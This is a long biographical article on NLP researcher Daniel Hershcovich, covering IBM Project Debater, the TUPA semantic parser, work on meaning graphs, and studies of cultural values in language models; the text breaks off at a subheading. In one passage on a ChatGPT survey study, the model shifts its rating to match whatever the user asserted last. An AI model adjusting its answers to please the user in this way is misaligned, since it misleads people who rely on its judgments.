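# Daniel Hershcovich: Career and Research, from Semantic Parsing to Culture in Language Models

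## His career and his work at IBM Research

Daniel Hershcovich is a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen. He works in natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. Much of his recent research concerns how language technology should handle cultural differences, including differences in what people value, what they eat and what offends them. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and generate language, have made that question more pressing. A model's answer to a question about how to treat an ageing parent, for example, reflects values that come partly from its training text, which some societies wrote far more of than others, and partly from the choices of the company that trained it. Hershcovich's homepage, *Daniel Hershcovich*, lists adapting language models across cultures and explicitly representing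 human values in them among his research interests.

Before Hershcovich studied culture in language models, he helped build a machine at IBM that argued with people in public. He also wrote TUPA, a program that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning, for his doctorate.

### From Haifa to Copenhagen

A short biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, says that Hershcovich worked on Project Debater, IBM's debating machine, from 2008 to 2019 (*Daniel Hershcovich*). Those dates cannot be quite right, because Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) write in *An autonomous debating system* that the project began in 2012. The eleven years probably cover his whole time at IBM, with Debater taking up the later part.

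The only solid evidence of his other work there is a paper on computer hardware rather than language, *Verification of Transactional Memory in POWER8* (Adir, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which lists him among its 17 authors. POWER8 was an IBM processor. Programs that run at the same time and share data usually rely on locks, which make one program wait while another finishes. Transactional memory avoids locks by letting a program group several instructions into a transaction, which must take effect as one indivisible step or not at all. Verification means checking that the chip behaves this way, which is hard because the instructions must look like a single operation to everything else on the machine.

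Hershcovich's first three papers on argument also date from 2014. Conference papers appear after the work they report, so he probably moved from checking processors to Debater between 2012 and 2014, though he may well have worked on both for a while.

He did his PhD while working at IBM. Ari Rappoport and Omri Abend supervised his thesis, *Universal Semantic Parsing with Neural Networks* (Hershcovich, 2019), which he submitted to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in February 2019. His programme was in the university's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, a less obvious place for a thesis on parsing than a computer science department. In the acknowledgments, he attributes the choice to an interest in human language and in learning languages that he found he shared with Rappoport.

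He moved to Denmark the same year. His Loop researcher profile, *Daniel Hershcovich*, lists two posts at the University of Copenhagen, first as a postdoctoral researcher and then as an assistant professor. According to the university's page *Core Natural Language Processing*, he led a project there in 2019 and 2020 on parsing several languages with the help of the public database Wikidata, and a fellowship from Israel's Council for Higher Education supported the project. He belongs to CoAStaL, an NLP research group in the Department of Computer Science. Anders Søgaard, a professor in the department, leads the group and most of the funded projects listed on the same page.

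Hershcovich is a tenure-track assistant professor at the University of Copenhagen. According to the university's job advertisements, academics in such posts have yearly evaluations and a mid-track appraisal, and become associate professors after at most six years if their final appraisal is positive. He still held the tenure-track title in autumn 2026, according to a jobRxiv advertisement for a PhD position with a deadline of 8 November. The advertisement lists him as a co-supervisor on a project about how language models interpret culture, and places CoAStaL within the department's AI Section.

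He has also done much unpaid work for the field's conferences. According to *User:DanielH*, his profile with the Association for Computational Linguistics, he has been an action editor for the association's reviewing system since October 2021 and was a senior area chair for one of its main conferences in 2025.

### Finding claims

Project Debater had to speak on motions that its builders had not prepared it for, so it had to find its arguments in existing text. Researchers call this argument mining, the automatic detection of claims and the evidence for or against them. Much of the earlier work mapped the structure of reasoning in documents full of argument, such as legal texts. The IBM group's task was simpler because it looked for single claims, but harder because it searched documents that are not argumentative by nature, such as Wikipedia articles, and wanted only claims relevant to a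 given topic.

Ran Levy, Yonatan Bilu, Hershcovich, Ehud Aharoni and Noam Slonim introduced this task in *Context Dependent Claim Detection* (2014). Bilu, Hershcovich and Slonim use the same notion of a context-dependent claim in *Automatic Claim Negation* (2015): a short, general statement that directly supports or opposes a given topic. The dependence on context makes the task harder, because a program cannot identify such a claim from the sentence alone. For example, the statement that inactive children run a higher risk of obesity is useful in a debate on compulsory school sport but not in one on bank bailouts.

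The detector learned from annotated training data, which is text where people have already marked the right answers. Aharoni, Hershcovich and six colleagues had built the collection from Wikipedia articles on controversial topics. Their annotators often disagreed, even though they only had to judge whether a candidate they were shown was a claim on the topic, not search for claims themselves. Bilu and colleagues give the mean agreement as a kappa of 0.39 for claims and 0.40 for evidence, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels this uncertain limit how precisely anyone can score even a good detector.

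By 2017, simple heuristics that used no labelled data had beaten the 2014 detector's precision (the share of returned sentences that really are claims), even though they searched a whole corpus. The task of detecting claims outlasted the detector, and Slonim and colleagues count it among those that the project was the first to formulate and that other researchers then took up.

In the finished system, argument mining ran in two stages. Before receiving a motion, the software split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed each sentence by its words, the people and places it mentioned, and the Wikipedia concepts it referred to. Once the motion was known, queries retrieved promising sentences, neural networks ranked them by how likely they were to be relevant arguments, and a further component classified them by the side they supported. Another component widened the search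 to related ideas. For a motion on the American two-party system, for instance, it might add arguments about multi-party systems, which the software then had to assign to the correct side.

### Turning a claim into its opposite

A claim detector shows the user only its highest-scoring candidates, so it misses some claims, and if the documents favour one side of a controversy, its list will too. Bilu, Hershcovich and Slonim tried to fill these gaps simply by negating each claim the detector had found. For example, "affirmative action is effective" becomes "affirmative action is not effective", which gives the other side a claim.

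The program looks for the first modal verb (such as "should"), present-tense verb or word ending in "n't". If that word is already negated, the program removes the negation. Otherwise, it inserts "not" after a modal verb or a form of "to be", unless the next word is an adjective like "unworkable", in which case it removes the prefix. It puts "does not" or "do not" before any other verb.

Before settling on these rules, the researchers had five annotators look at 200 claims. The majority thought a simple insertion or deletion would produce a negation for 128 of the claims, but thought the negation could plausibly be used in a debate for only 47. For example, one claim held that a selection process should not rest on an arbitrary or irrelevant criterion. Removing the "not" gives a clear, grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, but nobody would defend it in a debate.

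The main test used 1,240 claims, and five annotators judged each negation. By majority vote, 96% of the negations were grammatical, 85% were clear, 79% stated the opposite of the original, and 50% were usable. The usable share was about twice what one would expect from the first 200 claims, perhaps partly because the question had changed. The first group of annotators was asked whether a negation would be useful in a debate, while the second was asked whether it would be useful for rebutting the original claim, which is an easier standard to meet.

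So the team added a second stage to predict which negations people would accept. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that combines weighted features into a probability. The 19 features included the length of the claim, the rule that had produced the negation, and how common the new phrase was compared with the old one. For example, "undesirable side effects" appeared 120 times in the team's copy of Wikipedia and "desirable side effects" five times. The classifier was right 66% of the time. When it ranked the negations in test batches of 124, an average of 86% of the top five and 78% of the top twenty were usable.

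That might be enough for a system that needs only a few good lines. But Bilu and colleagues calculate that a classifier that judged clarity perfectly and ignored plausibility would be about 65% accurate, almost matching the real classifier's 66%. It would correctly reject the 15% of negations that were unclear, since none of those were usable, and accept the other 85%, of which 59% were usable (0.85 × 0.59 + 0.15 × 1.0 ≈ 0.65). The real classifier may therefore have learned mainly to avoid garbled sentences. The feature correlations also suggest this, since length had the strongest correlation with usability, at −0.35, while phrase frequency, the only feature meant to capture plausibility, had a correlation of 0.07.

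The finished Debater used a different method to answer its opponents. It listed claims the other side might make, checked the transcript of the opponent's speech for them, and replied with evidence from the newspapers or with counter-arguments that people had written or edited in advance.

### How well the whole system debated

In IBM's format, each side had 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the motion, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two minutes. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes between the two polls won. Debater made its official debut on 11 February 2019, the month Hershcovich submitted his thesis. It debated the champion debater Harish Natarajan on whether to subsidise preschool, and Natarajan won, as Nature Asia reported.

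One such debate is weak evidence either way. Beforehand, 79% of the audience already favoured subsidies, the side Debater was arguing, so Debater could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. Slonim and colleagues therefore ran a wider evaluation on 78 motions for the paper in *Nature*.

They first tested only opening speeches, because no other automatic system could take part in a full debate. For each motion they collected up to nine speeches: one from Debater, two from human experts, and the rest from other software or from arguments that people had written or checked. The other software included GPT-2, an early language model that the team had trained further for the purpose. Fifteen paid annotators read each speech without knowing its origin and rated on a five-point scale whether it was a good opening speech. Debater scored higher than all the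 other methods, including those that used human-written or human-checked arguments. It scored lower than the experts by a fairly small but statistically significant margin.

The second test came closer to a debate. Twenty annotators read Debater's opening speech, a human expert's speech against the motion, and Debater's reply, and rated whether the first speaker gave a "decent performance". The average rating was above the neutral 3 on all but three of the 78 motions, and was 4 or higher on 50 of them (64%).

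"Decent" is a low standard, and the comparison was easy. The controls were speeches from the weaker automatic systems and a version of Debater whose reply belonged to a different motion; no experienced human debater took the same test. The annotators also read the speeches, whereas a real audience would have heard them. The paper reports all of these limitations. Slonim, who led the project, also conceded in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system was still somewhat inferior to experts on average.

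Many of its mistakes came from misunderstanding the topic of the debate. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it brought in arguments about livestock. On whether to subsidise athletes, it focused on the damage that sport does to athletes' health and only partly addressed the subsidy. It also ran short of material when the newspapers had little on a subject or the filters removed too much. In a follow-up on 36 other motions, highly rated speeches averaged 1,496 words and low-rated ones 793, and the largest difference was in the text that came from argument mining.

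The Debater team presumed that no single end-to-end program could easily handle a task this complex, and built the system from dozens of separate parts. That view dates from the time of GPT-2, but general-purpose language models can now write a debate speech on request.

Hershcovich was one of the paper's 53 authors and belonged to the large group that designed and built the system; a handful of others planned the evaluation and wrote the paper. The scores are therefore a poor measure of his own contribution, but two parts of the design draw on papers he co-wrote. Mined arguments made up about 42% of what Debater said on the 78 motions, and the claim-detection task behind them goes back to the 2014 paper with Levy. Another 27% came from a store of general arguments, such as that bans tend to create black markets. Debater matched these to new motions using a method from *Argument Invention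 from First Principles* (2019). Hershcovich kept up his interest in computational argument in Copenhagen, where, as Ingeniøren's *Daniel Hershcovich* describes, he has connected it with food and sustainable diets.

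## The TUPA parser and the representation of meaning

Hershcovich's doctoral work dealt with the meaning within a sentence, whereas Project Debater mostly retrieved, ranked and classified whole sentences. His subject was semantic parsing, the automatic conversion of a sentence into a meaning representation, which is a formal structure, usually a graph, that records who did what to whom. He used Universal Conceptual Cognitive Annotation (UCCA), a representation that his supervisors, Abend and Rappoport, had published in 2013. They wanted a scheme that would suit many languages and that people without linguistic training could apply quickly. Annotators had already tried it on English, French, German and Czech, but no program could produce it until *A Transition-Based Directed Acyclic Graph Parser for UCCA* (Hershcovich, Abend and Rappoport, 2017) introduced TUPA, the Transition-based UCCA Parser.

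### What a UCCA graph records

UCCA breaks a text into scenes. A scene is an action, a movement or a state, and it has one main relation and at least one participant. "After graduation, John moved to Paris" is grammatically a single clause, but UCCA divides it into two scenes, one around "graduation", with John as a participant, and one around "moved", with John and Paris as participants. The reader has to infer that John is the one who graduated.

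A parser often cannot identify scenes from grammar alone. "After graduation" and "John's trip" each contain a scene, while "after 2pm" and "John's shoes" have the same grammatical forms but contain none.

As far as Hershcovich and his supervisors knew, no existing parser could handle three properties of these graphs together:

- **Several parents.** John belongs to two scenes, so his node hangs from both.
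- **Discontinuous units.** In "gave it up", the words "gave" and "up" form one unit with another word in the middle.
- **Nodes that stand for several words.** In "John and Mary's trip home", the participant is "John and Mary". Schemes that only link single words have to pick one of the two as the head of the phrase, and UCCA does not.

When a unit has several parents, the annotator marks one edge as primary and the others as remote. The primary edges alone form a tree, which ordinary parsers can produce. The remote edges turn the tree into a more general graph. They make up just over 1% of the edges in the Wikipedia test set, but without them the graph would not show that John is the one who graduated.

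### How TUPA builds the graph

TUPA works through a sentence from left to right and builds the graph one action at a time. It keeps the words still to come in a buffer, the items it is working on in a stack, and the nodes and edges made so far in a partial graph. At each step, a classifier takes the current state as input and picks one of these actions:

- SHIFT moves the next item from the buffer to the top of the stack.
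- REDUCE removes the top item from the stack once it needs no more edges.
- NODE creates a new unit as the parent of the top item and puts it at the front of the buffer.
- EDGE draws a primary edge between the top two items on the stack. It has a left and a right version, depending on which item is the parent.
- REMOTE draws a remote edge in the same way.
- SWAP moves the second item on the stack back to the buffer.
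- FINISH ends the parse when only the root is left.

NODE, EDGE and REMOTE also attach a label, such as Process (a main relation that evolves in time) or Participant. EDGE cannot give a unit a second primary parent, but REMOTE can give it any number of remote parents.

The parse of the example starts with an artificial root on the stack and all the words in the buffer. The table shows the steps, leaving out the comma, up to the point where John gets his second parent. G is the graduation scene and M is the moving scene.

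| Action | Stack afterwards | Front of buffer | New edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | root, After | graduation | |
| EDGE (Linker) | root, After | graduation | root → After |
| REDUCE | root | graduation | |
| SHIFT | root, graduation | John | |
| NODE (Process) | root, graduation | G | G → graduation |
| REDUCE | root | G | |
| SHIFT | root, G | John | |
| EDGE (Parallel Scene) | root, G | John | root → G |
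| SHIFT | root, G, John | moved | |
| REMOTE (Participant) | root, G, John | moved | G → John (remote) |
| NODE (Participant) | root, G, John | M | M → John |

John gets two parents because drawing an edge does not remove the word from the stack. It is still on top after the REMOTE action, so NODE can also make it a participant in the moving scene. The parser can then remove John and G from the stack, attach M to the root, and add "moved" and "to Paris" to M in the same way.

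SWAP handles discontinuous units. Suppose the stack holds a unit containing "gave", then "it", then "up". SWAP moves "it" back to the buffer, leaving the unit next to "up" so that EDGE can join them. Hershcovich and his supervisors sketch a proof that the full set of actions can build any graph of the required kind.

The classifier learns from graphs drawn by people. During training, a procedure called an oracle compares the current state with the human graph and marks as correct every action that leaves that graph reachable. When parsing new text, TUPA takes the highest-scoring action at each step and cannot go back to fix an early mistake.

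### Scoring and the 2017 results

The evaluation compares TUPA's edges with those in the human graph. Two edges match if they have the same label and the lower node of each covers exactly the same words. Precision is the share of the parser's edges that match, recall is the share of the human edges that match, and the F-score combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The example has nine primary edges, not counting the comma. If the parser labelled "moved" a State instead of a Process, eight would match and F would be 89%. Primary and remote edges get separate scores because remote edges are rare, and a combined score would hide failure on them.

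The team trained TUPA on 4,268 sentences from Wikipedia. They tested it on 503 others and, for a different kind of text, on 506 sentences from an English version of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*. No other UCCA parser existed for comparison, so they converted the graphs into simpler forms that existing parsers could learn, and converted the output back where necessary.

| Parser | Wikipedia, primary | Wikipedia, remote | Novel, primary | Novel, remote |
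|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUPA, bidirectional network | 73.5 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 25.3 |
| TUPA, simpler neural network | 64.9 | 16.9 | 62.5 | 9.7 |
| TUPA, linear classifier | 64.1 | 16.0 | 59.8 | 11.5 |
| LSTM Parser (trees only) | 69.9 | none | 63.5 | none |
| DAGParser (graphs of single words) | 58.6 | 1.0 | 53.4 | 0 |

Human annotators agree with one another at 80 to 85 on primary edges, so TUPA's 73.5 was a good start for a first parser. Much of this success came from its bidirectional network, which reads the sentence in both directions before the classifier chooses an action. With a simpler network and the same actions, TUPA did worse on primary edges than the LSTM Parser, which builds only trees. The LSTM Parser was also at a disadvantage, because even a perfect tree parser could have scored only 91 after the conversion.

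The actions mattered most for remote edges, which the tree parsers could not produce. TUPA still found only about half of these edges in Wikipedia and fewer than a fifth in the novel. Without the REMOTE actions, TUPA scored up to two points higher on primary edges. The task was somewhat easier than full UCCA parsing because the team left out participants that no word in the sentence expresses, as well as relations between sentences.

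### Learning from other representations

UCCA had little training data, while other schemes had much more. Hershcovich, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *Multitask Parsing Across Semantic Representations*, tried to use data from three of them. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents a sentence as a graph of concepts that are not tied to particular words. DM links the content words of a sentence by their roles in its meaning. Universal Dependencies describes grammar rather than meaning and covers many languages.

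The team converted these into one graph format so TUPA's actions could build any of them. One part of the network encoded sentences for every task, a second part encoded them only for UCCA, and each task had its own component for choosing actions. For the three extra tasks, the parser predicted the shape of the graph without its labels. This kept those components small, so most of the learning happened in the shared part.

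The best combinations raised the primary score from 73.6 to 74.9 on English Wikipedia and from 69.0 to 71.0 on the English novel. In French, where the parser had only 413 UCCA sentences to train on, the score rose from 67.6 to 70.1, and in German it rose from 72.5 to 73.2. These gains were small but statistically significant, while the changes in the remote-edge score on English Wikipedia were not significant.

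Why the extra data helped is less clear. In a comparison on 100 sentences, the grammatical graphs matched UCCA's structure better (83.6) than DM (56.0) or AMR (24.2), yet DM helped the most on average. The datasets also came from different kinds of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the representation from the effect of the kind of text.

### Other teams overtake TUPA

Hershcovich and five colleagues then opened the problem to other teams at SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in which teams work on the same problem and data. Hershcovich, Sulem and colleagues (2019) describe the result in *SemEval-2019 Task 1*. In the closed tracks, teams could use only the supplied UCCA data and a few standard tools, while the open tracks allowed other resources. French had only an open track, with 15 training sentences, so teams had to carry over what their systems had learned from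 English and German. Eight teams entered, and TUPA served as the baseline.

| Track | TUPA | Best entrant | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, closed | 72.8 | 77.4 | 4.6 |
| English Wikipedia, open | 73.5 | 80.5 | 7.0 |
| English novel, closed | 67.2 | 72.7 | 5.5 |
| English novel, open | 68.4 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| German novel, closed | 73.1 | 83.2 | 10.1 |
| German novel, open | 79.1 | 84.9 | 5.8 |
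| French novel, open | 48.7 | 75.2 | 26.5 |

The best entrant in every row is HLT@SUDA, from Soochow University in China. It originally came second in French, but the organisers disqualified the team above it for training on some of the test data. Jiang and colleagues (2019) report in *HLT@SUDA at SemEval 2019 Task 1* that they had submitted the wrong French output, and that the correct one scored 77.1.

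HLT@SUDA, a Chinese system, won by converting UCCA graphs into trees, parsing them with a method from grammatical parsing, and restoring the remote edges with a separate classifier. Two years earlier, TUPA had beaten tree-based parsers. HLT@SUDA also did better than TUPA on remote edges, which TUPA's extra actions were designed to handle. It used Google's language model BERT in the open tracks, but led the closed tracks without it. TUPA showed that a program could parse UCCA, but a tree-based method soon outperformed its way of building graphs directly.

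Shared tasks at the CoNLL conference in 2019 and 2020 widened the contest from UCCA to several meaning representations at once.

### Do language models need meaning graphs?

Models like BERT also learned a good deal of linguistic structure without being given graphs, so it was no longer obvious what the graphs were for. In Copenhagen, much of Hershcovich's work on meaning tested whether explicit structure still added anything.

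In an early test using brain recordings, Abdou, González and colleagues (2021) trained BERT further so that its internal links between words followed UCCA, DM or Universal Dependencies (*Does injecting linguistic structure into language models lead to better alignment with brain recordings?*). They then measured how well a simple linear model could predict BERT's representation of a text from brain scans of people reading it. For a chapter of *Harry Potter*, with each scan covering a few words, all three kinds of structure improved the predictions. For short encyclopedic passages, with each scan covering a sentence, Universal Dependencies helped for seven of the eight readers, DM for four and UCCA for none.

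UCCA came last in both cases, but this is weak evidence about how people represent meaning. Training BERT on the UCCA corpus made the match worse even when only the plain text was used, without the graphs, so the choice of texts may explain the ranking. Hershcovich, the fourth of the five authors, and his colleagues give the same warning.

#### Combining familiar parts in new ways

Hershcovich also turned to a more practical kind of semantic parsing, which translates questions into database queries. In *Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata* (2021; published in a journal in 2022), Cui, Aralikatte and colleagues asked whether models can handle new combinations of familiar parts. For instance, a model that has learned "male actor" and "marry" separately may have to parse "Did Lohengrin's male actor marry Margarete Joswig?" The team adapted an English dataset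 to Wikidata, which gave 124,187 questions with matching queries, and used Google's translation service to produce Hebrew, Kannada and Chinese versions.

When the test questions resembled the training questions, the strongest models got at least 90% of the queries exactly right in every language. When the test questions combined the parts in new ways, the best average scores were 38.3% in English, 36.3% in Chinese, 33.2% in Hebrew and 32.1% in Kannada. A model trained only on English almost always failed in the other languages, scoring between 0.2% and 1.5% on new combinations and at most 7.2% on familiar ones, so changing language was a problem even without new combinations.

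In a follow-up, *On Evaluating Multilingual Compositional Generalization with Translated Datasets*, Wang and Hershcovich (2023) found that machine translation had introduced errors into many questions. One question asked whether Erika Mann's spouse had executive produced a film, but the Chinese version called the spouse an executive. They judged 28.6% of a sample of 42 translations unacceptable and wrote translation rules for Chinese and Japanese instead. They also tested another multilingual model, mBART50. Trained on English, it scored 37.7% in Chinese and 35.4% in Japanese, compared with 55.2% in English.

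Changing the model mattered more than improving the translations. mBART50 scored 35.0% on the old machine-translated Chinese questions, while the earlier model, mT5, stayed near zero even on the new ones. The failure of this kind of transfer reported in 2021 was therefore largely specific to mT5.

#### Law and logic

The most direct tests of whether graphs help used AMR, not UCCA. In *Can AMR Assist Legal and Logical Reasoning?*, Schrack, Cui and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions as text, as automatically parsed AMR graphs, or as both. When models had to pick the correct holding of an American court case from five options, text scored 0.74 with or without graphs, and graphs alone scored 0.51 to 0.53. On logic questions from China's civil service exam, text alone scored 0.28 and both versions with graphs scored 0.27, when guessing would give 0.25.

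The team still saw some promise in the logic results because the text model and the graph model got different questions right, but the overlap between them was close to what chance would produce. The text model answered 182 of the 651 questions correctly and the graph model 173. Two unrelated guessers with those scores would share about 48 correct answers (182 × 173 / 651), and the models shared 50. The graph model also got 75 questions right in all three of its runs, compared with about ten expected from random guessing. This is weak evidence too, since a model that relied on the same useless cue in every run would be just as consistent.

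Schrack and colleagues thought poor parsing was the main obstacle. Almost half the sentences in the logic questions were missing from the graphs, and on the legal task the graph-only model did better when its graphs were more complete. Yet the model that had both text and graphs scored about the same however complete the graphs were. An outside study, *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), also gives some reason to doubt that better parsers would help much. It found that AMR graphs drawn by people worked about as well as automatic ones for finding names in text, though that is only one task, and an easier one than legal reasoning.

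In later work on law, Hershcovich and Supriti Vijay tested whether graphs might make predictions fairer by removing irrelevant detail. In *Can Abstract Meaning Representation Facilitate Fair Legal Judgement Predictions?*, presented at a workshop on negative results, Vijay and Hershcovich (2024) predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The AMR models were less accurate overall than models that used the text. Their performance varied less with the applicant's age and the country on trial, but more with the applicant's gender. A model that does badly for everyone will show small gaps between groups, and Vijay and Hershcovich conclude on their poster that even the apparent fairness "resembles a random baseline".

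Later results from other researchers are mixed. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether one sentence follows from another, and did worst when given only the AMR graphs. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered no too often. But *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning* (2024) reports gains on seven tasks from altering AMR graphs by logical rules and turning them back into sentences, which then serve as extra training examples or additions to the prompt. Graphs may be more useful for producing text than for replacing it as a model's input.

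Hershcovich does not seem to have explained in print why he moved away from meaning representations. The disappointing AMR results probably did not start the move, because he was already arguing in 2022 that meaning is not always shared across cultures. The work on queries suggests one connection between meaning representations and culture. Wang and Hershcovich note that Wikidata leans towards English-speaking cultures and that speakers of other languages may want to ask about things it does not contain, a problem that even perfect translations of English questions would not fix.

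## Culture and values in language models

In 2022 Hershcovich and 13 co-authors, most of them in Copenhagen, set out a framework for cross-cultural NLP, language technology that accounts for differences between cultures as well as languages. English speakers around the world have different norms, while the Nordic countries have fairly similar cultures despite having several languages. A program can therefore handle a language well but still work poorly for many of its speakers.

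### Four ways in which cultures differ

In *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022), Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues sort cultural differences under four headings. Linguistic form and style is how people express things. For example, a Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, which would sound rude in English. Common ground is what speakers can assume they share, including the categories they use. A translator who meets the Danish word "kop" may need to see the object to know whether it is a cup or a mug. Aboutness is what people care to talk about. Researchers often test opinion-detecting programs on beer reviews, which mean little in a culture without beer. Objectives and values are what people want, including from the technology itself. Researchers usually want an automatic summary to be brief, for example, but users in other cultures may not.

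The headings overlap. For example, levels of formality in Japanese belong under style, but they also reflect a social hierarchy. The framework is a way of sorting problems, so an experiment could not confirm or refute it.

Its most practical consequence is for translation. Even a translation that preserves the meaning of the original can confuse readers who don't know the cultural references. Researchers commonly judge translations by whether they preserve meaning, and UCCA rested on the related hope that one scheme for meaning could suit many languages. To follow the sentence "I saw Merkel eating a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE", readers need to recognize a German chancellor, a doughnut, a bakery and a train. A translator can explain these references or replace them with local counterparts. In a May 2023 talk, *Cultural Adaptation with and of Language Models*, Hershcovich showed an American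 version in which Biden eats a Boston Cream from Dunkin' Donuts on the Acela.

The German sentence could be true while the American one is false, so this kind of adaptation is unsuitable for news reports and contracts. It suits texts that people want to use or enjoy, such as the recipes Hershcovich later worked on. Adaptation also makes automatic scoring unreliable, because the usual scores compare a translation with one or a few reference versions, and a good adaptation may not resemble any of them.

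Hershcovich and colleagues want language technology to respect the values of its users' cultures, but also to reduce harmful bias, such as sexism, which is often part of those values. They call this an "impossible position" and say that it is not their place to resolve it. They advise working with members of the culture concerned, who can best judge which of its attitudes can be challenged.

That advice has limits, because members of a culture disagree and the people a norm harms may be the last anyone consults. In his 2023 talk, Hershcovich asked who decides on the target culture, and listed researchers, practitioners, users, affected communities and regulators. His example of a regulator was China's internet authority, which had declared the month before that AI-generated content must reflect "the core values of socialism".

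### The 2023 ChatGPT study

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Hershcovich and five colleagues tried to measure its values. For *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou et al., 2023), they gave it 24 questions from a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Most ask how important something is, such as time for one's personal life, on a scale from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance).

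The team asked about an average person in the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain. They asked the questions in English for all five countries, then in the local language for all but the United States. They also tried a second English wording, which replaced "for an average Chinese" with a phrase about the Chinese "culture setting".

The survey condenses the answers into six scores. Power distance is acceptance of unequal power, and uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with ambiguity. Masculinity, in Hofstede's sense, is a preference for achievement and competition over care. The other three are individualism, long-term orientation and indulgence, which is freedom to enjoy life. Each score uses its own four questions. For power distance, the formula is:

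35 × (question 7 − question 2) + 25 × (question 20 − question 23) + C

For an average American, ChatGPT's answer to question 7, on being consulted by one's boss, counted as 2.5, and its answers to the other three counted as 2. That gives 35 × 0.5 + 25 × 0 = 17.5, plus a constant, C, that the researcher chooses. The team set C to zero for every dimension.

They then compared the order of ChatGPT's six scores with the order of the human scores for the same country, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the correlations, with p-values in brackets.

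| Country | English | English, reworded | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 (0.12) | 0.41 (0.42) | |
| China | −0.77 (0.07) | 0.32 (0.54) | 0.54 (0.27) |
| Germany | −0.66 (0.16) | −0.14 (0.79) | 0.20 (0.70) |
| Japan | −0.06 (0.91) | 0.12 (0.82) | 0.14 (0.79) |
| Spain | 0.26 (0.62) | −0.06 (0.91) | 0.32 (0.54) |

Cao and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT aligned best with American culture, and that English prompts made its answers vary less across cultures and biased them towards American values.

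The American figure is easy to check by hand. In Hofstede's published scores for the United States, the six dimensions from lowest to highest are long-term orientation, power distance, uncertainty avoidance, masculinity, indulgence and individualism.

| Dimension | ChatGPT's score | ChatGPT's rank | Human rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term orientation | −60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
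| Masculinity | −40 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Power distance | 17.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Individualism | 35 | 4.5 | 6 | 2.25 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 35 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Indulgence | 75 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10.5, and for six items the correlation is 1 − 6 × 10.5 / (6 × 35) = 0.70.

#### How much the correlations can bear

With only six points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to reach p < 0.05, and none of the preprint's comparisons with human scores does. The only significant correlation, 0.93, is between ChatGPT's own answers about Spain in English and in Spanish. On their workshop slides, Cao and colleagues concede that significant scores are hard to obtain with such measures.

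The effect of language is also hard to separate from that of wording. Switching from English to Chinese raised the correlation for China from −0.77 to 0.54, but rewording the English prompt raised it to 0.32.

The correlations also depend on the constants added to each dimension. Using the same constant for every dimension would leave the order unchanged, but Hofstede's method does not require this. Adding 50 points to individualism alone would raise the American correlation to 0.83, which would count as significant, while adding 50 to long-term orientation alone would lower it to 0.52.

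One supporting figure also looks wrong. The preprint reports that 79% of questions about China got the same score in English and Chinese. But all six dimension scores changed, so at least six of the 24 answers must have changed, and the share cannot be above 75% unless the team counted slightly different scores as the same.

In a side experiment, the team challenged one of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT first rated the importance of interesting work to an average Chinese person at 1.5. The rating changed to 2.5 when the user objected that Chinese people care more about other things, to 3.5 when the user mentioned a Chinese friend who did not care about interesting work, and to 1 when the user insisted that everyone in China finds it extremely important. The team thought ChatGPT could distinguish useful from irrelevant information, but the friend's opinion shifted the rating as much as the general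 claim did. It seems more likely that ChatGPT adjusted its rating to fit whatever the user had said last.

Cao and colleagues published the study at a workshop in Dubrovnik in May 2023. The conclusions in that version's abstract are the same as those in the preprint.

### Does ChatGPT promote American values?

Two months later, Hershcovich put the result much more strongly in a University of Copenhagen press release, *ChatGPT promotes American norms and values* (2023). He said that ChatGPT presents American values even when people ask about other countries, and so "promotes American values among its users". He also called it "a kind of cultural imperialist tool", though perhaps unintentionally so. The press release overstated one result by reporting that ChatGPT, when asked in Chinese, called interesting work "of little importance". The answer recorded in the preprint was "of moderate importance".

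#### What models answer by default

Later work gives fairly good support to the idea that models lean towards American, or at least Western, values when the prompt doesn't mention a country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) tested five GPT models released between 2020 and 2024 and found that their answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

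Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's survey to eight models and compared them with six countries. Five models, including GPT-5 and both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came closest to the United States. GPT-4 aligned with every country tested except the United States.

Asseri and Asseri (2026) point out in *Calibrated to Whom?* that the constants behind the published country scores are unreported, so nobody can say how far a model's scores really are from a country's. The survey's manual also allows comparisons only between groups of people matched on everything but nationality, and a language model is not such a group.

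*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It compares answers question by question on two other surveys, so it needs no constants. Ten American and ten Chinese models were compared with thousands of people from the two countries, and all 20 models answered more like the Americans. Prompting the models in Chinese or assigning them a Chinese persona reduced this tendency only slightly. Because the study covers only two countries, it cannot distinguish American values from Western ones.

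#### What they answer about other countries

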